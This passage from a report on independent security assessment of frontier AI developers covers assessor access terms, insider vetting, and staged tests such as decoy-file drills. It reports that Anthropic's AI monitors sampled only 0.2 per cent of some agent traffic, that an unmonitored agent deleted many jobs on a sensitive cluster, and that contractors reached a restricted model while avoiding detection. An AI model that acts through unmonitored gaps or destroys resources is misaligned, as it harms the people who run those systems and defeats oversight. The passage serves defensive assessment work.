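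### OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors

The November assessments set terms for interviewing a frontier developer's staff, though they are not security accreditations. Apollo Research, which is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, has described its terms in some detail. The table combines the terms Mowshowitz quotes with reporting by NPR and by UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The last column applies the terms to the Northmere example.

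| Matter | Apollo's terms | If Northmere used them |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of interviewees | OpenAI authorises the staff whom Apollo may question; Apollo can suggest others | Northmere could leave out the on-call engineers |
| Staff who come forward | If they are not on the approved list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation | An engineer could not raise the recovery account in confidence |
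| Using what staff say | Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | The assessor could report the 12 repairs after checking the logs |
| Withheld information | OpenAI may cite technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but may not hide data just because they are unfavourable | Northmere could call the backup log a security risk |
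| Redaction | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | A reader might see the finding without the session counts |
| Disagreements | Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest, and explain how this or a redaction limits its conclusions | A reader would know that something was missing |
| Publication | Apollo will publish two reports, with its methods, conclusions, limitations and the questions it could not assess | Customers could read more than a pass or fail |

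An attestation here is a formal statement by the company that a fact is true. Requiring either an attestation or independent proof has some merit, because it stops an assessor from publishing office gossip, and seeking independent proof is much like checking statements against records. But some important facts leave no record. If several engineers said that managers had pressed them to skip a safety check, Apollo might have no document to prove it, and could then publish what they said only if OpenAI attested to its own misconduct.

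The terms for staff who come forward are worse. A person with something serious to report is likely to approach an assessor quietly, and may not be on a list the company wrote. The terms require Apollo to involve OpenAI before the conversation reaches anything of substance. Coming a few weeks after the dismissals, this requirement will probably discourage the people an assessor most needs to hear from.

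Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that outsiders need these conversations to find their own blind spots. She also said that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages are relevant to security too, because an engineer at Northmere who wrote "just use the recovery account" would more likely have done so in a chat than in a ticket. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

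OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and can use a process to get official statements about what they learn informally. ITPro quotes the company as saying that the access it gives assessors lets them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

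The lack of standards is a fair excuse for some of the limits, because nobody has settled how outsiders should handle a company's private messages, many of which have nothing to do with safety. But it is a poor excuse for OpenAI choosing the interviewees, since an assessor can keep secrets just as well whoever picks them. OpenAI could have let Apollo choose freely, while excluding particular people for stated reasons.

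### Protecting people who talk

Northmere's engagement letter already lets the assessor choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager present. Before the interviews, Northmere should also tell all staff in writing that answering the assessor's questions about C1 to C5 is part of their job and doesn't breach their duty of confidentiality. The notice should list any excluded subjects, such as training methods, and name someone to ask when in doubt. Such a notice would have made a dispute about permission at OpenAI much easier to settle, though it would not have stopped the company from dismissing anyone.

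The assessor should give staff a confidential way to make contact outside Northmere's own email and phones, and should not promise more confidentiality than it can provide. If only three engineers use the recovery account, a manager who reads about it in the report will guess who told the assessor. It is safer to confirm what the engineer said from the backup log and cite only the log. Interviewing more people than necessary also makes a worried engineer harder to identify, because they can then be one of 30 names on the schedule.

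At the next assessment, the assessor can check what happened to those 30 people. If a tenth of Northmere's staff leave in a normal year, about three of the 30 would be expected to leave anyway, and there is about a 7 per cent chance that six or more would. Six departures would therefore justify questions but would not prove reprisals, and a single dismissal a week after an interview might deserve more attention than all six.

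Leavers may have signed away the right to criticise their employer. CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* reports that in May 2024 OpenAI apologised for making departing staff choose between promising never to disparage the company and losing their vested shares. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it released former staff from the promise unless it was mutual. Northmere should write to each leaver, waiving any such terms for conversations with the assessor, since people rarely reread their contracts and may assume they are not allowed to talk.

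California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law, if their work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. But the law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, not to a private assessor. An engineer who tells Northmere's assessor about a shared password may therefore have little protection beyond the promises in the engagement letter. Northmere should make those promises directly to its staff, because an engineer may be unable to enforce a contract between Northmere and the assessor.

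## Checking the controls on trusted personnel

Trusted-personnel controls govern who may hold sensitive access, limit what one person can do with it, and detect and end its misuse. Customers rely on them to prevent situations like the one at Northmere, where a thief on the staff could have used the same shared account as the engineers who repaired crashed training runs. An assessor can check almost all of these controls from records and simple tests, but cannot tell from records whether the staff deserve the trust.

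### Four groups of controls

RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* separates the measures a company takes before it trusts someone, such as vetting, from those it applies while that person is trusted. An assessor should treat limiting, monitoring and removing access separately, because they leave different records.

| | Criterion | Best evidence | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
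| Deciding whom to trust | Everyone passes identity, background and conflict-of-interest checks before first reaching the weights, and again every few years | Dated results from the screening firm, compared with the date of first access | People start work while their checks are pending, or nobody repeats the checks |
| Limiting what one person can do | People have only the access their jobs need, a second person approves each grant, and nobody who uses the weights can change permissions or delete logs | Permissions drawn from the live system, and attempts to break the rules with a test account | Old exceptions survive, and approvers don't read the requests |
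| Noticing misuse | The company logs every route to the weights, investigates alerts within a set time and gives staff a way to report concerns about colleagues | A staged misuse, and records of what staff did about past alerts | Some routes have no log, or nobody follows up the alerts |
| Ending access | People lose access within one working day of leaving or changing roles | Leaving dates from payroll and suppliers, compared with permissions | People who change roles keep old permissions, and suppliers don't report departures |

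A year without alerts proves little, because it could mean either that nobody misused their access or that the alarm is broken. The assessor could test the alarm by staging a misuse. With written consent from one senior manager, an engineer would copy a decoy file at three in the morning, and the assessor would time how long security staff take to call the engineer.

A company's monitors can also work but check very little of its traffic. A security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic's automated monitors read all of some kinds of internal AI traffic but only 0.2 per cent of another kind. The cyber incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating all occurred in that other kind. If an agent sent 100 suspicious messages there, random sampling at that rate would have about an 18 per cent chance of picking even one. In another incident, an unmonitored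 agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster, and Anthropic discovered this only through the damage.

These monitors watch AI agents, but a dishonest employee could exploit the same gaps by having an agent do the work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, reports that the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

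People who change roles within a company often keep their old permissions, because they are still on the payroll and nothing prompts a review. Jasmine Wang says she kept access to an executive's email this way at OpenAI. Contractors are harder to track, since a supplier may move a technician to another client and not tell Northmere until weeks later. The assessor should get leaving dates from the supplier and test every credential the person held, because a key issued to a program can still work after the company has closed its owner's account.

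### What the standards ask and what developers disclose

RAND's scale starts to cover insiders at SL3, with an insider-threat programme and limits on what staff can do with the weights. Only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed were insider-threat specialists, compared with 20 who worked in information security. The personnel measures may therefore have had less specialist scrutiny than the technical ones.

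The EU's Code of Practice calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. It also calls for training staff to recognise and report insider threats, and for protection against theft or sabotage by the models themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on basic security practices recommends giving people the least access they need, requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on critical tasks, and dividing duties between teams. It also recommends keeping permission records up to date, monitoring behaviour for anomalies, and training staff to hold one another accountable. It does not mention background checks, so a developer could follow every recommendation in it without checking anyone's past. The omission doesn't show that the Forum's members skip vetting, because the Forum calls the brief a starting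 point, drawn from members' publications and discussions with their security experts.

Developers have published more about access limits than about vetting. According to the blog post, Anthropic's August report lists ten controls that protect its weights. Several restrict staff, including two-person approval for access to the weights, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts and central monitoring for anomalies, but none involves vetting them. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten controls without identifying which, so a reader can't tell whether two-person approval has exceptions.

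*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting models that companies use internally, rates frontier developers' security at roughly SL3. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its ASL-3 protections still don't cover threats from sophisticated insiders. The essay gives no separate evidence about controls on staff.

### What a screening record proves

When a developer says it vets its staff, customers may take this to mean that the staff are trustworthy. An assessor can confirm that the screening took place. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach AI companies, defines a human insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. By that definition, people become insiders through their actions, and screening records compiled beforehand can support only a guess about those actions.

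Even a record that screening took place may be wrong. In 2014 the US Justice Department accused USIS, then the largest private supplier of background investigations to the federal government, of submitting at least 665,000 cases as complete without the quality review its contract required. The company settled in 2015. An assessor who only counted completed cases would have found nothing wrong.

Northmere's assessor should take the names of the 150 people who can reach the weights from the permissions system, and ask the screening firm directly for the date and type of each check on them. For a few of these people, the assessor should also ask for details of the checks, such as which former employers the firm called and which court records it searched.

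A clean record provides no assurance about a recruit if it belongs to someone else. SecurityInfoWatch's *From Malicious to Manipulated* describes North Korean IT workers who got jobs at US companies under fabricated identities. Northmere could meet each recruit in person, inspect an original identity document, and confirm that the person who starts work is the one it interviewed. The assessor would look for a dated record of that meeting.

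Screening by suppliers can be especially weak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their answers. Outside suppliers vetted these people, and Anthropic concedes that many of those suppliers could not have screened out even people seeking known types of chemical or biological weapons.

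From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were also off for these users, as was the logging of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. These contractors could talk to the models but had no access to the weights. A certificate that all Anthropic employees had passed a background check could have been accurate throughout, but it would not have covered the 50,000 contractors.

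### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose 2 of Northmere's 2,000 staff are malicious, and a screen catches half of malicious people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. On average, it flags about 101 people, of whom 1 is malicious, and misses the other malicious employee.

A flagged person is therefore about 99 per cent likely to be honest. Northmere could not fairly dismiss all 101 flagged employees, and investigating each of them thoroughly would take a lot of time for one result that might still be inconclusive. Passing the screen is also weak evidence of honesty, since it lowers the chance that an employee is malicious only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,900.

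Even a much better screen would produce mostly false alarms, because honest employees far outnumber malicious ones. If it caught 90 per cent of malicious employees and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of honest ones, it would flag about 20 honest employees and, on average, fewer than two malicious ones.

### Research on clearances and nuclear staff

The US National Research Council did a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a study of lie-detector screening for the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. It imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test set to catch 8 of the spies would also fail nearly 1,600 honest employees, while one set to fail only about 40 honest employees would let 8 of the spies pass. The Council concluded that the test was too inaccurate to rely on for screening, and warned that overconfidence in it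 could endanger security. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

Screening before hiring also misses people who turn against their employer later. Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure examined more than 120 insider cases for its *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013). In about three quarters of them, the insider had acted on their own initiative after joining, and only 6 per cent were deliberate infiltrators. The study covered only insiders who had been caught, so it may undercount skilled infiltrators, and vetting may have kept others out. Even so, its results are a good reason to repeat checks after hiring.

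Nuclear programmes screen personnel continuously. Under its Personnel Reliability Program, the US military vets people who work with nuclear weapons, keeps reviewing their health and conduct, and expects colleagues to report worrying changes. Colleagues don't always report them. In 2014, during a drugs investigation, the Air Force discovered by chance that dozens of nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom base in Montana had cheated in proficiency tests or known about the cheating and kept quiet.

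*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, 2014), which draws on past insider cases at nuclear sites and elsewhere, advises managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem or that people will read warning signs correctly. At Northmere, the assessor could look for evidence that managers had received reports about colleagues and acted on them, since a reporting line that nobody has used in three years may not be working.

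Software might apply security criteria more consistently than busy managers do. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation*, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) consider using AI tools for this in nuclear security. They warn that the tools could disrupt work and give attackers new targets, and they also raise concerns about privacy and fairness.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement of how well vetting works at AI companies. Recent writing on the subject mostly applies lessons from older fields, and companies have little reason to publicise thefts by their own staff.

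### Limits on access are easier to verify than character

We can use the same two malicious employees to compare how much different controls help. We assume that each is equally likely to be any of Northmere's 2,000 staff, and that either would steal the weights if they could.

| Control | Chance that a theft is possible |
|---|---|
| None, so any of the 150 people with access can act alone | 14% |
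| A screen that catches half of malicious people | 7% |
| Access for 30 people instead of 150 | 3% |
| Access for 150 people, but a theft needs two of them to cooperate | 0.6% |

The last figure holds only if the second person refuses every suspicious request. If approvers approve every request without reading it, the chance returns to 14 per cent. All four figures are probably too low for a real company, because a thief would look for a job with access to the weights.

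The assessor can verify the two limits on access by counting the 30 people in the permissions system and trying to approve a request from the same test account that made it. But the assessor can't verify that the screen catches half of malicious people, because nobody knows which employees are malicious. Complete records aren't evidence of this, since Northmere's records would be just as complete if it bought a worse screen next year.

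Limits on access do less to protect research secrets. Two-person approval can't stop an engineer from telling a competitor about a model's architecture, so Northmere would depend much more on choosing trustworthy people and treating them well.

### Whether vetting deters

Vetting may also discourage malicious people from applying. Suppose four such people would have joined Northmere if it did no vetting, but the prospect of a background check deterred two of them. Vetting would then have halved the risk before screening began, and the arithmetic above would understate its value.

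Screening applicants plausibly deters people with something to hide, such as a conviction or an undisclosed tie to a competitor. It less plausibly deters North Korean IT workers, who can apply to many companies under false names and lose little when one rejects them. A foreign intelligence service can also approach someone whose record is clean. Screening at hiring doesn't deter an employee who decides to steal only after several years, but repeated checks might, as might two-person approval and alarms that staff know about.

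An assessor can't count the people whom vetting deterred from applying. But deterrence depends on potential applicants believing that the checks are real, and the assessor can establish whether Northmere carries them out. Deterrence is therefore a good reason to require vetting and verify that it happens, but it isn't evidence that the people who did apply are trustworthy.

### Legal limits and personnel files

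Some proposals for screening go well beyond background checks. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* suggests screening recruits for "dark personality traits", including self-promotion and emotional coldness, and monitoring employees for stress, financial trouble, bragging and suspicious hours. Stress and long hours are common in the week before a launch, so such monitoring would flag much of an AI company's staff. Staff who know their employer treats stress as a warning sign may also hide it, making a real problem harder to notice.

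The law restricts these methods as well. US disability law generally forbids medical examinations before a job offer, and a personality test that can reveal a mental disorder may count as one. US federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. An American employer needs an applicant's written permission to buy a background report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. In the EU, a private company generally needs specific legal authority to process criminal records.

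A criterion that required identical checks everywhere could force Northmere to break the law in one of its offices. A safer criterion would list what Northmere must establish, such as identity, past employment and outside interests, and require the strongest check that local law permits. The assessor should then record which checks took place in each country.

US law generally forbids private employers to reject applicants because of their national origin. It also restricts rejection because of citizenship status, with exceptions where a law or government contract requires it. Rejecting applicants by nationality to keep out foreign spies is also unfair, and nationality is a poor guide to loyalty. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, was born in Wisconsin, and a foreign intelligence service that can't place its own citizens in a company can try to recruit employees of other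 nationalities.

The assessor needs evidence from personnel files but does not need to read about anyone's debts or illnesses. Northmere could provide redacted files that replace each name with a code and show only the type of check, its date and the decision. To match the codes to the access list, the assessor would need help from someone who holds the key linking codes to names, preferably a neutral person whom both sides trust.

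A witnessed tally reveals even less. A personnel officer opens each file in front of the assessor, who records only whether it contains the required check and whether that check was completed before the person's first access. The assessor chooses the order of the files and confirms some of the reference numbers with the screening firm, since Northmere could have written the files itself. The engagement letter should state which method the assessor will use, so that Northmere can't cite privacy halfway through the assessment as a reason to withhold everything.

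The tally should also cover results. A screen that flags about 5 per cent of people will flag seven or eight out of 150 on average, and has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of flagging nobody. So if Northmere has screened 150 people for access, including those it rejected, and flagged none of them, the screen is probably much weaker than Northmere claims. If the screen flagged anyone, the assessor should read a redacted account of how Northmere resolved each flag. The tally might also show that the screen rejects one nationality far more often than others, although with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

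### The contractor and Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of companies because it was good at finding software vulnerabilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen.

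Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reprints more of Bloomberg's report. The unnamed person had permission to use Anthropic's models because of contract work evaluating them. A data breach at the AI training startup Mercor had revealed the format Anthropic used for earlier models' online locations, and the group used it to guess the new model's location. They built simple websites with the model and avoided questions about hacking to make Anthropic less likely to notice. The person said they could also reach many other unreleased Anthropic models.

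Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a possible breach of its Mythos model and said it had found no breach beyond a supplier's systems (CBS News, *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, called a leak "bound to happen" and estimated that thousands of people had access at the 40 or so approved companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*).

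Anthropic's August risk report gave more detail about an incident from that April. According to The Next Web, an outside tip led the company to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They took no weights or customer data.

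The Next Web doesn't connect this incident with Bloomberg's report, but the two accounts probably describe the same events, because the model, the month and the involvement of suppliers' contractors match. They differ on the method. Bloomberg's source described legitimate permission and a guessed location, while The Next Web described a flaw and an improperly obtained key.

Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it from the tip, but its own monitoring had apparently missed the contractors for weeks. Other organisations do no better on average, taking 67 days to contain an insider incident, according to a 2026 Ponemon Institute finding cited in Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*.

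None of Northmere's five criteria would have covered this case, because all of them protect the weights and the contractors only used the model. Northmere could have an accurate list of copies, perfect approval records and a fully vetted staff of 150 while strangers used its unreleased model every day. Extending vetting to the suppliers' staff would probably not have helped much. According to Bloomberg, the group were enthusiasts who wanted to try new models, and a background check is unlikely to detect that.

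An access limit would have been more useful, and Northmere could add one as a sixth criterion. The system would block any account, including a supplier's, from using an unreleased or restricted model unless the account had approval for that particular model. The assessor could check this without access to any real model by trying to reach a dummy model from an ordinary contractor's account. Northmere would set up the dummy model at an address that follows its usual format.

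If the system allowed the request, Northmere would have the weakness that Bloomberg's source described. If the system refused it, the assessor would still need a penetration test of the suppliers' platforms for flaws like the one Anthropic reported. Northmere's contracts with its suppliers would have to permit that test.

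## Deciding what the evidence supports and wording the certificate

Northmere's assessor now has a year of records, notes from 30 interviews and a tally of vetting files, and has to decide what they support. Most of the evidence supports narrower claims, such as that former employees lost their access on time, than the one customers would like to read, which is that the weights are safe.

### Matching claims to evidence

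The table lists claims that a developer might want on its certificate, starting with the one that takes the least evidence to settle.

| Claim | Least evidence that can settle it | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Northmere's rules require two people to approve access to the weights | The dated policy | – |
| Everyone who left lost access within one working day | Leaving dates from payroll and suppliers, compared with permission logs | The policy proves only that someone intended this |
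| Every access to the weights had prior approval | All approvals, compared with the logs of every route to the weights | Nobody can remember 1,200 cases, and a sample can miss the few bad ones |
| Northmere would stop or notice a capable intruder | Attacks on the working systems, without the model | Defences that look sound one by one can fail in combination |
| The model's safeguards prevent it from helping to build a weapon | Tests on the model itself | Documents describe what the safeguards should do, not what the model does |
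| No insider will ever steal the weights | None | An honest employee can become dishonest after the assessor leaves |

An assessor does not need access to the model to check when employees left, and asking for it gives the developer a fair reason to refuse. A more common mistake is to gather too little evidence for the claim being certified. For example, an assessor might confirm that two people approve each request, then write that no employee could take the weights alone, even though a storage administrator may be able to bypass the approval system.

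The claim about intruders needs an argument as well as a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise of "advanced security red teaming, using third parties where appropriate", meaning staged attacks by hired experts. The reviewers gave the developer only 10 per cent for proof that its containment measures were sufficient. They point out that staged attacks gather evidence, but the company must still argue that its measures are enough. They also object to "where appropriate" because it makes outside checking optional.

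Northmere's case could list the routes a criminal group or an insider might take to the weights. Beside each route, the assessor would note the record or test that covers it, or write "untested". A customer could then see that nobody had tried the route through the cloud host.

### Four tests that need no model

A penetration test is the broadest way to check a developer's defences without access to its models. Three smaller tests check particular defences: simulated phishing, a drill with a harmless decoy file in place of the weights, and unannounced checks of two-person approval.

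| Test | What it adds | Cost and risk | What a failed attack proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Finds small weaknesses that combine into a way in | Several specialists for some weeks; may interrupt a training run | This team could not get in from this starting point in the time it had | That a better or more patient team would fail |
| Simulated phishing | Shows whether staff report a suspicious email and whether a stolen password is any use | A few days' work; staff may resent the trick | This email fooled nobody | That the next email will fool nobody |
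| Decoy-file drill | Times how long security staff take to stop a theft | Some days of preparation; may set off a real emergency shutdown | Staff noticed this copy, on this route, at this speed | That they would notice a slower copy or another route |
| Unannounced approval check | Shows whether approvers read requests | About an hour per attempt; may make approvers slow in a real emergency | These approvers refused these requests | That every approver would refuse a more plausible one |

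**A failed penetration test is weak evidence.** If half of all teams with a criminal group's skills could break into Northmere, a single hired team would still fail half the time. Northmere would need five independent teams to fail to rule out that success rate with 95 per cent confidence, and 14 to rule out one in five. A developer is unlikely to hire 14 teams, so the assessor should ask the one team how far it got, which alarms it set off and what it would have tried with another month. A successful attack is much stronger evidence because it proves that a way in exists.

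C5 specifies where the testers start, and the engagement letter should also specify what they report. GovRAMP's *Penetration Testing Requirements Guide* (2020), written for companies that sell cloud services to US state governments, outlines the attack paths for a test and what the testers must report. Keeping these rules fixed lets a customer compare one year's test with the next.

**Phishing tests should measure what happens after someone clicks.** Suppose the assessor sends a fake email to the 150 people who can reach the weights and nobody clicks. The true click rate could still be 2 per cent, and at that rate a second email of the same quality would have about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one click. Northmere should therefore assume that someone will eventually click. The assessor learns more by checking whether a password stolen this way opens anything and how quickly someone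 reports the email.

**The decoy drill can measure a safety margin.** If the weights take up 2 terabytes and Northmere limits outgoing data to 10 megabytes a second, copying them all out takes about 56 hours. If security staff stop the drill after five hours, 9 per cent of the file has been copied out. The testers should also try a slow copy. At a tenth of the speed, a thief would need 23 days, but an alarm set to detect large transfers might never go off.

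Northmere's monitoring software must treat the decoy as it would the real file. If the software recognises the weights by a digital fingerprint, staff must register the decoy's fingerprint too, or the drill will make the defences look worse than they are. Whoever registers it should not warn the people on duty.

**Approval checks should test more than one approver.** In an unannounced check, a colleague who knows about the test requests access to the decoy store with a poor reason, such as "needed for work". If approvers refuse all 20 such requests, as many as 14 per cent of similar requests could still get through. A real thief would succeed more often by choosing an approver known to be careless. The assessor should therefore test as many approvers as possible, and report only totals so that nobody loses a job over a test.

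Staged attacks are sometimes a waste of money. *Red Teaming for Program Managers* advises against them if the security problems are already known, if a compliance check would be enough, or if the client is "not prepared for an extreme answer". Northmere's shared recovery account, for example, is already known from the backup log, so Northmere should close it rather than pay someone to break in through it.

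### Scoring rules

After deciding which criteria the developer met, the assessor needs a rule for combining the results into a verdict. Suppose a longer version of Northmere's profile has 40 criteria and Northmere meets 38, or 95 per cent. It missed one because a few staff were late for refresher training, and the other because exports of the weights don't need anyone's approval. The table shows the verdict under three rules, and what would change if Northmere fixed the export problem.

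| Scoring rule | Both criteria missed | Only the training criterion missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with a pass mark of 90% | 95%, pass | 97.5%, pass |
| Every criterion must be met | Fail | Fail |
| Every critical criterion must be met, plus 90% overall | Fail | Pass, with a deadline for the training |

The missing approval is obscured in the average, as it could be in HITRUST's. It is visible under the strict minimum, but late training then counts as equally serious. Only the rule with critical criteria leads to a sensible result in both cases.

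Giving important criteria more points can improve an average, but it helps less in a long profile. If every other criterion in the 40-criterion profile is worth one point, export approval must be worth at least five for a company that lacks only that approval to fail. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls, adapted from NIST's main catalogue, to protect against organised cybercrime and insiders. In a profile of that length, export approval would have to be worth 30 points. If every control were worth the same, a company could leave out 13 of the 262 and still score 95 per cent.

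A strict minimum also works badly for a list that long. Even if a company had a 99 per cent chance of meeting each control, and failures were independent, it would have only a 7 per cent chance of meeting all 262. An assessor who had to fail almost everyone would be tempted to overlook small faults, and might then overlook large ones. A strict minimum is reasonable for the five criteria in Northmere's short profile, because each protects against a different way of losing the weights.

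The people who write the profile should mark the critical criteria before the assessment starts, since a developer that already knows its weak points will argue that they aren't critical. A criterion can be treated as critical if failing it would, by itself, let one of the named attackers take the weights. FedRAMP's *Threat-Based Risk Profiling Methodology* is a starting point because it scores and ranks security controls based on threats.

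Whatever the rule, the assessor should name the missed criteria. In December 2019 the US Defense Contract Management Agency checked how RAND protected sensitive government information. It found RAND compliant, with a score of 106 out of 110, and gave the numbers of three requirements that needed a plan of action. Readers can look up those numbers in the NIST standard and learn that one requirement concerns multifactor login and another concerns approved encryption, which the score alone would not have shown.

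Some criteria will be left undetermined because someone refused to hand over the evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. Northmere's assessor should count an undetermined criterion as missed when scoring, because otherwise Northmere would score higher by hiding a failure than by admitting it. The certificate should still list the criterion as undetermined, since a refusal doesn't prove that the control failed.

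### AVERI's four levels of assurance

A verdict is of limited use to a customer who doesn't know how confident the assessor is. Financial auditors already distinguish limited assurance, where they typically write that they found no sign of a problem, from reasonable assurance, where they write that the accounts are sound.

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage presented a new nonprofit think tank, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI. The levels describe confidence in the auditor's conclusion rather than the safety of the company, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's security is terrible.

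| Level | Duration | Access to models | Access to the company | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of a model | Written statements, an organisation chart, some confidential information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box, with samples of training logs | Extensive internal documents; interviews across several functions | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
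| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, for all models | Any system, process or decision; relevant internal messages | Collusion between several parties; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Weights, training data and the settings in use | Several independent audit teams; inspections at short notice | Wholly new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest this group might include any company that, in the past year, had a system within three months of the state of the art. They loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the top two levels.

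An assessment based on documents and interviews has no level on this scale, because even AAL-1 involves testing a model. But Northmere's assessor examined the company much more thoroughly than AAL-1 requires. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, while Northmere's assessor compared every access grant with the logs, interviewed staff from several teams and relied mainly on direct evidence. This examination of the company is close to AAL-2 and can miss the same things, including long-running concealment. An accurate description is "direct evidence about the organisation, no evidence about the models", with no AAL number. A lead auditor who also had access to the models could use Northmere's assessment as one component of a full AAL-2 audit.

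This mismatch is a fair objection to the scale. One number combines the length of the audit, access to models and access to the company, although a claim about departing staff needs only access to the company. A customer who cares about theft could reasonably prefer Northmere's assessment to an AAL-1 audit that consisted mostly of prompting a chatbot. But a scale with separate scores for each kind of access would be harder to explain to buyers, and developers would advertise whichever score was highest.

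Buyers may also mistake the AAL number for a security rating, especially because RAND's security levels look so similar. A company could have SL2 protection, which isn't designed to stop insiders, and an AAL-3 audit confirming it. The label "AAL-1 audited" could also mislead, because work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some other professions' standards. Brundage and colleagues concede this, but they include the level because it is better than a company assessing itself.

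Scholl's objection that paid verifiers will compete on leniency applies mainly to the two lower levels. Brundage and colleagues would require AAL-3 auditors to be paid by someone other than the companies they audit. At AAL-2 they ask for cooling-off periods and a spread of clients, which reduce the incentive to be lenient but don't remove it.

Giving auditors more access also increases the risk of theft. If ten auditors at Northmere could access the weights, the number of people who could steal them would rise from 150 to 160. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest vetting the auditors, dividing sensitive material between them, or using cryptographic proofs that reveal only the answer to a specific question. Such proofs are still too slow to use on frontier models.

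The paper also describes its levels as preliminary sketches and its cost estimates as having "very high uncertainty". When it appeared in early 2026, it judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Without agreed criteria, two auditors working at the same level could check different things. The hardest problem is showing that nothing is missing. For example, a person can carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and auditors can't easily prove that nobody has.

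Practice has since moved towards the higher levels. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have desks and hardware at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. An AAL-3 auditor could examine any system, so this arrangement appears to fall short of that level. Anthropic is also developing two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish.

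### Two certificates for Northmere

Suppose the assessment ends with mixed results. The assessor found no unlisted copies of the weights, and everyone who left a relevant role lost access on time. The penetration testers failed to remove the decoy. But engineers had used the recovery account without approval, and the cloud host withheld some of its records. Northmere's marketing department drafts this certificate:

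> Northmere has passed a comprehensive independent security audit. Its AI models are secure against theft by criminals and insiders, in line with RAND SL3. Northmere vets all its staff and approves every access to its models. This certificate is valid for three years.

Much of this is wrong or unsupported. The assessor never found Northmere secure against insiders, and the phrase "in line with RAND SL3" suggests that someone checked a full SL3 list when the profile had only five criteria. The vetting tally covered the 150 people who can reach the weights, not all 2,000 staff. The engineers' use of the recovery account disproves the claim that Northmere approves every access. A hospital reading the draft wouldn't learn that the assessor couldn't finish checking the cloud host.

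Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement if major risks fall outside the scope. That mistake is more likely when the certificate doesn't state the scope at all. The Center for Democracy and Technology cautions that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people, as it would if a hospital relied on this draft.

The assessor's own version is longer:

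| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
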